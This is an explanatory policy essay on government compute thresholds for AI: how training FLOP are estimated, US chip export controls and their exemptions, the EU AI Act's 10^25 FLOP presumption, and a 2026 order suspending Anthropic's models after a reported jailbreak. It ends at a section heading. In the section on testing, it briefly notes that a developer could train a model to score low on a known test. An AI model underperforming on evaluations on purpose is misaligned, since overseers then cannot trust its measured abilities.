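# Government Limits on AI Computing Power, Their Exemptions, and the Charge of Regulatory Capture

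## How computation is counted, limited and exempted

Limits on AI computing power are rules that attach legal consequences to an amount of computation. Some apply to hardware. For example, a government may restrict the sale of chips above a certain speed, or require the owner of a very large data center to report it. Others apply to training, the long calculation in which a developer adjusts a model to text, images or other data until it performs well. Export controls on fast computers go back decades, while limits on training are recent. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, identifies the first training limit as President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). President Trump later revoked the order. The European Union adopted its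 AI Act in June 2024, with a threshold of 10^25 operations.

Nearly all such rules also exempt some parties, such as developers who certify that their models are safe or buyers on an approved list. Critics see these exemptions as a way for leading companies to keep their lead. The complaint is hard to judge without some arithmetic, because a limit that looks like a simple physical quantity depends on choices about what to count.

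### Totals and speeds

The word "compute" can refer to an amount of arithmetic or to the speed at which it is done, and a rule has to distinguish the two. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. The total arithmetic in a training run is measured in FLOP, while the speed of a chip or data center is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has traveled, and in that comparison FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

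Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of NVIDIA's A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. A developer would need about 53,000 of these chips to perform 10^25 operations in a week, or a tenth as many to do it in ten weeks.

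A limit on speed therefore applies to whoever owns the machine, regardless of what runs on it, while a limit on total computation applies to the developer of a model, who can reach it even on slow hardware by training for longer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, cites a figure for each, 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster of chips and 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling for training. A cluster of that speed, running at full capacity, would reach the training ceiling in about 28 hours.

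Even specialists confuse operations per second with total operations. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute thresholds in operations per second, but the values it lists, from 10^24 to 10^26, are totals for training runs. A machine that performed 10^26 operations per second would need more than 300 billion A100s. The mistake does little harm in a policy paper, but in a statute it would set a limit that nobody could reach.

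### Why count operations at all

Ideally, a regulator would test models for danger, but a developer can run tests only once a model exists, when the money has been spent and the model may be open to theft. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that no standard testing method exists, that two competent evaluators may reach different conclusions about the same model, and that it is far harder to prove the absence of a dangerous ability than its presence. A developer could also train a model to score low on a known test.

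Computation avoids these defects or has them in a milder form. Companies plan large training runs months ahead because they must reserve tens of thousands of chips, so they know roughly how much computation a run will take before it begins. Outsiders can check the figure because cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour. Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that these records show the amount of computation without exposing a model's design or its data.

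The other attraction of a compute threshold is that reaching it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, counting only chip rental and assuming a rental price they call "rather optimistic". Salaries and failed experiments add to the cost. A high threshold therefore exempts universities, small companies and individual researchers without naming them, and covers only developers who can presumably afford lawyers and safety staff.

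The amount of computation used in training is relevant to safety because it is loosely connected to what a model can do. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in which a model's error on data it has not seen falls fairly smoothly as training computation increases along with data and model size. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored near zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and the score jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. That explanation does not help regulators much, because all-or-nothing scoring is what matters for many dangerous tasks.

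Computation is a less direct measure of danger than of ability, because danger also depends on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler argue that computation correlates with error, error with ability, and ability with risk, each imperfectly, and they conclude that computation is only "a very crude proxy for risk". The proxy fails most clearly for small specialized models, which no threshold aimed at large general-purpose models would catch. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug discovery tool, to search for the most toxic molecules it could find, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

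*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) takes the objection further, arguing that researchers have an incentive to train with less computation, which steadily weakens any fixed threshold, and that most well-known commercial developers do not publish their totals. The second problem is a reason to require reporting. The first is more serious, and is a strong objection to treating the total as a measurement of danger. It is a weaker one to Heim and Koessler's position that the total should only select models for closer examination, because a crude filter can still save work if a more exact assessment follows.

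### Two ways to estimate a training run

A developer has to estimate how much computation it uses, and the European Commission (2025) explains two methods in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The first works from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens (the words and fragments of words that the model processes during training). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The calculation then runs backward through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations.

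Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta published the inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total. The model therefore lies well above the European line and well below the one in the American order.

The amount of training data matters as much as model size in this formula. One of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly twice the 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for another example, which has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens.

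The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many developers now build mixture-of-experts models, which divide the parameters into groups and use only some groups for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still calls the formula the standard approximation but counts only the active parameters. By that count, a model with 400 billion parameters that used 40 billion per token would have a tenth of the training compute of a dense model of the same size trained on the same amount of data.

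The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilization, the share of that peak which the chips actually achieve. Utilization runs well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. In the case of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta lists 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA's H100, the successor to the A100. NVIDIA puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports utilization between 38 and 43 percent. With 41 percent as the middle value, the sum is:

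(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost a fifth more than the first method gave. Lost time probably explains part of the gap, since Meta's engineers logged 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone, and chips idle during a restart may still count toward the hours. Neither answer is wrong, and the difference does not matter for most purposes. At Heim and Koessler's rental price of $1.80 an hour, the 30.84 million hours would cost about $56 million, roughly double what their estimate of $7 million per 10^25 operations implies.

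The choice of peak speed can change an estimate much more. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit format, twice the 16-bit figure, because shorter numbers take less work to process. Using the wrong peak in the formula doubles or halves the estimate. The Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever the format, so a company that trains in 8 bits can reach a given total in about half the chip time it would need in 16 bits, if utilization stays the same.

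Developers may estimate computation by any method, so long as they document their assumptions and believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. This generous margin is harmless far from a threshold, but it matters close to one. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold of 10^25.

### What belongs in the total

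Both methods leave open which computation counts. Training usually has a main phase, pre-training, followed by fine-tuning and other work that teaches the model to follow instructions or use tools. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to the computation, and about 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They also argue that downstream developers fine-tune models so often that constant re-measurement would burden everyone. But they report that the work after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Their percentages also date from 2024, and the case for excluding this work weakens as developers put more of their computation into it.

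The European Union's AI Act counts computation more broadly, covering the cumulative amount that goes into a model's abilities before release. The Commission has explained what this includes. If a developer uses a model to write 100 training samples and keeps the best ten, the computation behind all 100 counts, unless the resulting data are publicly accessible. If a developer merges two models, it must include the computation that produced both. Safety tests do not count, nor do failed experiments that produced nothing but knowledge for the staff.

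In distillation, a developer trains a new model, often a smaller one, to imitate an existing "parent" model. The Commission does not count the computation used to train the parent toward the new model's total. This is practical, since the parent may belong to another company or may have served many other purposes. But it means a distilled model can have much of the ability of a model trained with far more computation, while its official total remains modest.

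### From reporting to prohibition

Crossing the line can mean very different things, and proposals range from mild to absolute.

A reporting duty is the least demanding kind of rule. The developer must tell the government that it is training a large model, or plans to, but does not need anyone's permission. It may also have to hand over test results and describe its security. Some versions extend the duty to cloud companies, which must then identify their large customers.

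The next type of threshold triggers safety duties. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious accidents. The developer still decides whether to go ahead, and the authorities intervene afterwards if they judge the work inadequate. The European Union's AI Act uses this type of threshold. It sets up a rebuttable presumption, which means that a model whose total computation exceeds the threshold is legally assumed to be risky unless its developer shows otherwise.

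A license requirement makes training or releasing a model unlawful until an authority agrees. If the government does not respond, the project must wait, whereas without the requirement it could continue. Delay therefore harms even a developer whose application eventually succeeds. Several proposals combine levels, with registration for smaller models and a permit for larger ones.

The strictest limit is a hard cap, an amount of computation above which nobody may train or operate a system. In its pure form, developers cannot apply for permission to exceed it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that in practice such schemes tend to include narrow exceptions, for instance for an international consortium that works on safety or for models with strong evidence that they are safe.

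The effect of a compute threshold depends on the requirement attached to it. A reporting duty at 10^25 FLOP would have required Meta to file some paperwork for Llama 3.1 405B, while a cap at the same level would have forbidden the model. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more reversible the requirements based on it should be, and that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. They would use a compute threshold to trigger scrutiny and a few precautions, and base lasting obligations on tests of what the model can do.

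A hard cap breaks that rule because it relies on the crude measure alone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* accepts that computation is only a proxy but defends limits on it because they permit action before uncontrollable abilities appear. The disagreement is about timing. A cap forbids a lot of harmless work for little gain if tests can find a dangerous ability while there is still time to contain it. But if the danger can arise during training itself, testing afterwards is too late, and a crude limit set in advance may be the only kind available.

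### Who is let out

A threshold already frees everyone below it. Beyond that, the same few kinds of exemption recur, often several in one law:

- Self-certification frees a developer that formally declares its own model to meet a standard, usually with penalties if the declaration proves false.
- Outside certification gives the same relief after a separate body, public or private, has examined the model or the company.
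- Approved-buyer status lets customers or countries on a government list obtain chips or computers without a fresh license for each purchase.
- Size exemptions spare companies whose revenue, spending or workforce falls below a stated figure.
- Open-source or research status frees a model because anyone may download and change it, or because it has not left the laboratory; the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the think tank Open Future (2025) quotes, leaves out models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.
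- Official discretion allows a minister or an agency to release a particular model or company from a duty, and sometimes to impose the duty on one that the general rule would miss.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of open-source models may be exempt from the AI Act's basic duties, but must still meet its additional duties if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

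The value of an exemption depends on the limit it lifts. An exemption from a reporting duty saves a company some paperwork, one from a licensing requirement may save it months, and one from a hard cap lets it do what the law forbids all its rivals to do. The stricter the limit, the more a company can gain by influencing how its exemptions are worded.

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its leading firms, instead of the public. It can happen when a rule is written or later, when officials apply it. Exemptions attract the charge of capture because whoever writes or grants them decides who may compete. An official who keeps a list of approved buyers chooses which companies get chips, and a private certifier can delay a newcomer's model while an established company's model goes on sale. The charge fits some exemptions better than others. Exemptions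 for small firms and open-source projects favor challengers, at least on paper, while certification favors companies that already employ people who can prepare the evidence it requires.

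## Export limits on computer performance and their approved-buyer exceptions

The United States has restricted exports of fast computers since the Cold War, so export controls provide the longest record of how a limit on computing power works in practice. The controls are meant to protect national security. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, describes how a foreign government could use such machines to simulate nuclear explosions, design weapons or manage a battlefield. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, has a similar aim for AI chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the purpose is to restrict China's access to technology that would modernize its military.

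Export controls restrict chip sales according to who the buyer is. An American company may buy as many chips as it can afford, and no export rule requires it to test the models it trains on them. The history of these controls is therefore poor evidence on whether compute limits prevent accidents, but better evidence on how fast a performance limit goes out of date, how manufacturers design around it and who gets an exception. A safety rule based on computing power would face the same problems.

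### Ceilings that rose with ordinary computers

In the 1990s officials measured computer performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), cautions that this figure does not show a machine's actual performance on a particular task.

In 1992 the Commerce Department required a license to export any computer above 195 MTOPS. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, and the government sorted countries into four tiers. Close partners such as Canada, Japan and Western Europe needed no license. A second tier, which included South America and much of Southeast Asia, could buy machines up to 10,000 MTOPS without one. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third tier, with a lower ceiling for military buyers than for civilian ones. Iran, North Korea and a few others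 could buy practically nothing. McLoughlin and Fergusson trace the ceiling for the third tier, which was the one that mattered most:

| Year of announcement | Ceiling for China, Russia and similar destinations (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 (before the tiers) |
| 1994 | 1,500 (before the tiers) |
| 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian |
| 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian |
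| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

A later report with the same main title, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), counts seven revisions to the performance limit since 1993, which raised it nearly a thousandfold, mostly in the last two years. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001), the forerunner of BIS, repeated a 1999 promise to review the policy every six months. Even that schedule barely kept up with new computers. New desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many office machines would have exceeded the 1996 civilian ceiling. BIS's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) reports that in December 2003 the bureau stopped requiring licenses for all computers up to 190,000 MTOPS, except for exports to embargoed destinations.

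The figure of 190,000 came from the approximate speed of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had asked for the increase in a letter, and the President predicted in his report to Congress that such servers would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies named in the report and found that only one, Unisys, was making them. Commerce officials told GAO that they had not formally studied foreign availability because industry had made its case informally. GAO also found little analysis of the machines' military uses, although the law required such analysis.

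The State Department accepted some of this criticism but replied that the controls had already stopped working because buyers could link smaller computers together. A Defense Department analysis, however, had concluded that linked computers did not match a single powerful machine. GAO's *Export Controls*, an earlier report on the increases of 2000, had faulted the government for ignoring clusters that already exceeded the new limits. Industry clearly got the limit raised with little independent checking. But a higher limit helps every exporter, so the episode is weak evidence for the narrower complaint that leading firms use rules to keep rivals out.

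Export limits are also a poor precedent for safety rules. An export ceiling loses its purpose once foreign buyers can get similar machines elsewhere, because it then costs American firms sales without denying the buyers anything. Wider access does not remove the reason for a safety limit, because a dangerous amount of computation is no safer when more people can afford it.

The 1996 reform also let an exporter ship a computer without applying for a license if it certified on its export documents that it met the conditions of a license exception, a standing permission in the regulations. Another GAO report from 1998, *Export Controls*, as summarized by Justia, records that the number of computer licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Companies became responsible for screening customers, and the information they sent to the government was incomplete. In those years, Russia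 reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the license rules and installed them at the site where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. A Sun Microsystems computer also turned up at a Chinese military research institute, allegedly sold without a license by a Hong Kong distributor.

### A new measure for AI chips

By 2001 GAO and two expert panels had recommended abandoning MTOPS, partly because it ignored memory and the connections between machines. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of countries that coordinate export controls, replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance in December 2005, and the United States followed in 2006. The new measure counts floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, in units of "weighted teraflops".

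Scientific simulations need numbers of that length. AI training mostly does not, and developers use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers for speed. A chip could therefore be excellent for AI and score modestly on adjusted peak performance. In October 2022 BIS began to control AI chips with a different calculation, which the regulations now call total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

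Multiplying operations per second by the bit length cancels most of the advantage of short numbers. A chip reaches the original threshold of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. The European Commission's method for training runs doesn't adjust for bit length.

The formula gives these results for three NVIDIA chips at 16 bits:

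| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 4 percent above |
| H100 | 989 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 3.3 times as high |
| H20 | 148 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | about half |

The H20, designed for the Chinese market, was NVIDIA's second attempt to fit under the limit. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had slower connections. In October 2023, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, BIS replaced the connection test with a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. It also created a "gray zone" of weaker chips that exporters had to report to BIS before shipping. The density test makes it harder to avoid the limit by combining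 many small chips.

The gray zone for chips of moderate density began at a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400, and NVIDIA's H20 had a TPP of 2,368. NVIDIA also gave the H20 fast memory, which TPP does not measure but which is very important for running a finished model. In April 2025, the Commerce Department required a license for the H20 anyway. Each version of the rule measured a real aspect of performance, but the manufacturer kept capabilities that the rule did not cover.

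### License exceptions, approved customers and the AI Diffusion Rule

An exporter of AI chips first calculates the chip's TPP and performance density, then checks the destination, the buyer and the headquarters of the buyer's parent company. If the sale requires a license, the exporter can apply for one or look for an exception. In April 2024, BIS split its main exception for AI chips in two (Publicnow, 2024). The exporter must tell BIS about a sale under Notified Advanced Computing but not under Advanced Computing Authorized.

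A third route is approved-buyer status, which BIS grants by examining a company once and naming it a validated end user. The company must accept conditions on security and use. In return, it gets chips faster and more predictably than a competitor whose suppliers must apply for a license for every order.

President Biden's administration made this status central to its AI Diffusion Rule, which it published in January 2025. The rule would have required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world and then relaxed the requirement by country, by company and by quantity. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* sets out the parts:

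- Eighteen close allies formed a first tier with few restrictions. Most other countries fell into a second tier, where each had a fixed allotment of computing power. Arms-embargoed countries such as China stayed under the strictest controls.
- Data-center operators from the United States or another first-tier country could apply to become universal validated end users. One approval would cover many countries, with limits on how much of their computing power they could place in each region.
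- Operators from second-tier countries could apply for national validated end user status, with a cap for each country where they built.
- Small orders needed no license. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) gives universities and research organizations as examples of the buyers this would help.

The rule also controlled the export of some model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the aim as keeping adversaries from developing advanced AI models, so even this provision was more about who could obtain advanced AI than about safety.

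NVIDIA called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and argued that it would stifle competition. Foreign governments also objected. The countries that would have faced caps included Switzerland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, according to the law firm O'Melveny. NVIDIA's opposition complicates a simple account of capture, since the leading chipmaker stood to lose sales. Large American cloud companies had more to gain, because they could probably have met the security conditions and built in a second-tier country while a local competitor depended on the national cap. The rule never took full effect, so there is no way to check whether they would have benefited.

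On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticized the rule for its burdensome requirements and for the diplomatic damage of demoting dozens of countries to second-tier status. An under secretary told enforcement staff to ignore the rule. Any company that had planned its data centers around validated status in early 2025 had prepared for a system that the announcement ended. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty about which parts still applied.

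### What governs chip exports in late 2026

Two rules from 2026 have changed the older controls on China. The first followed President Trump's announcement in December 2025 that NVIDIA could sell its H200 there in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government, JD Supra reports. Officials had normally refused applications to export such chips, under a presumption of denial. Since January 2026 they have decided case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 2022 threshold.

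BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attaches a long list of certifications to this relief. The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will not wait longer for chips because of the sale;
- shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of its shipments to American customers;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

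An independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must also test a sample from each shipment. This kind of outside certification is easy, because the laboratory compares a chip's measured speed with a written number. The rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so a manufacturer cannot design a new chip to fit the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. The government based the limit on existing products and named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, much as the 2002 ceiling had followed the Itanium server.

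The second rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and concerns chips that never enter China. A Chinese company can use American chips over the internet by renting computing power from a data center in, say, Malaysia. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments this way. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this threshold at about 750 H100s or H200s. At 40 percent utilization, that many H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations at 16 bits.

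Linked data centers count as one under the threshold, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the chips between buildings. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already in a data center can also come under the rule if the operator later takes on Chinese customers.

Before November, exporters already needed licenses for about 40 countries and for Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because chips sent there could end up in China. It formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule, along with the low-volume exception and the data-center version of validated end user status.

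Other exemptions remain. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that recipients headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in the five added countries without a license, subject to monthly reporting. Computing power used only to recommend products or content to consumers does not count toward the data-center limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an exception for certain preapproved entities in the United Arab Emirates and another for chip designers on an approved list. Factories need a license to transfer certain advanced chips from a designer that is neither "approved" nor "authorized". Designers from Israel, among other countries, cannot use the "authorized" category, so they must obtain approved status from BIS or face delays that an American competitor avoids. Of these rules, this one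 best fits the complaint about entry barriers, although a designer's treatment depends more on its nationality than its size.

BIS may also have exceeded its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no chip or software. The bureau had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

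### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The Commerce Department has also used export controls against particular AI models, without setting any threshold. On June 12, 2026, it ordered the AI company Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

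A warning from Amazon reportedly led to the order. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) says that Amazon had given the administration a report on a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, which made Mythos 5 a threat to national security, and that White House officials then worried about Chinese access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the government had not released the order, so the public could not check this account against it.

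The department lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic announced the notice on Twitter, and Willison (2026) reproduced it. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, attribute the removal of the controls to informal negotiations. They add that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model and that this restriction ended the same way.

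Without published criteria, other developers could not tell what had triggered the suspension order, what they would have to do to get a similar one lifted, or whether a company with worse connections in Washington would have waited longer. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this style of government "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rulemaking. Still, eighteen days is a short suspension, and officials who learn of a serious weakness may need to act faster than a formal procedure allows. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a statutory process that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical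 facts".

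## The European Union's 10^25 threshold and the ways out of it

When the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026, other developers had no published criteria to consult. The European Union's AI Act sets out in advance which models count as especially risky, what their developers must do and how they can object. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

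The Act places its duties on "providers", meaning anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. A company can be a provider wherever it is based, even if it gives the model away.

### How 10^25 operations lead to legal duties

The rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other developers can build into their products. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model's actual range of abilities takes precedence over the compute figure. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess, transcribe speech or predict the weather is outside the rules if it does nothing else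 well. A drug discovery tool like MegaSyn would probably be outside them too.

Some general-purpose models also pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which the European Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day or from others with an equivalent impact. Under *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve, although the compute threshold is fixed.

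The Commission can also designate a model that has not reached 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must consider a list of criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces. The list begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*. It must document the model for the authorities, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. *Article 55* adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

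- The provider must evaluate the model by current methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU.
- It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will, but the rules do not amount to a licensing requirement. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts and to report it to two significant figures.

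Providers may exclude from that total the computation used to train reward models, which score another model's answers while it learns. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that counts computation differently takes a risk.

### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

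A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must show that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, size, data and training techniques. It then considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP and whether it is among the most advanced models at the time. The provider's arguments succeed only if they "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

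This test favors companies that are behind. If a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and it scores well below the leading models on every major benchmark, the developer has a reasonable case for exemption, which gets stronger as the leaders pull ahead. A leading company has almost no case, and it cannot cite its safety measures as grounds for exemption, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

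This exemption gives little support to the charge that exemptions protect the leading companies, but it is not generous to their challengers either. The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. If the Commission intends to refuse, it must first send the provider a draft and hear its reply. If it accepts, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can then reverse its decision, or designate the model later on other grounds.

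No provider appears to have announced a successful rebuttal. This is weak evidence that none has succeeded, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not its decisions on individual arguments. An outsider could infer a success only if a model known to exceed 10^25 FLOP were missing from the list, and even then the model might have been left off for commercial secrecy, which the Act protects.

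Under a separate procedure, the provider of a model that the Commission has designated may request reassessment six months after the decision, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons". If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model only passed 10^25 FLOP. The provider of a model that was among the best in 2025 but is ordinary by 2027 could therefore keep its extra duties unless the Commission raises the threshold or agrees to reconsider.

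### Research, open-source and older models

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models until they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, adds that a second article excludes such models from the entire Act. A developer decides for itself, without applying for the exclusion, that a model is still in research, and the Commission may later disagree.

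Disagreement is most likely over models that a company uses only internally. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A bank that uses its own unreleased model to decide loans would be covered. An AI company that uses an unreleased model to write research code is a harder case, because the code may or may not be essential to something it sells.

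Open-source developers do not have to document their models or give information to companies that build on them, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. None of these exemptions apply if the model poses systemic risk. They would therefore not cover Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download it, but Austria's regulator places it above the threshold, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

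The European Commission also defines open source narrowly. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, change and pass on the model, and the weights must be public. A license that forbids commercial use does not qualify, nor does one that requires large customers to negotiate separately. The developer may sell optional support but may not charge for the model or make users give up personal data, except where security requires the data. The developer may forbid especially dangerous uses, provided the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups. Meeting all these conditions helps a small developer only modestly, mostly by saving paperwork.

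The timetable gives existing models a more valuable exemption. Providers have had to meet the Act's duties since August 2, 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027. The Commission treats everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run, including later fine-tuned versions, as the same model. So a company that released a model in early 2025 could apparently keep improving it for two years before the duties took full effect, while a newcomer's first model had to comply at once. The Commission has promised to give "particular consideration" to companies releasing their first model with systemic risk, which narrows the gap but depends on its goodwill. The advantage also shrinks as models from early 2025 become obsolete.

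### When a modified model gets a new provider

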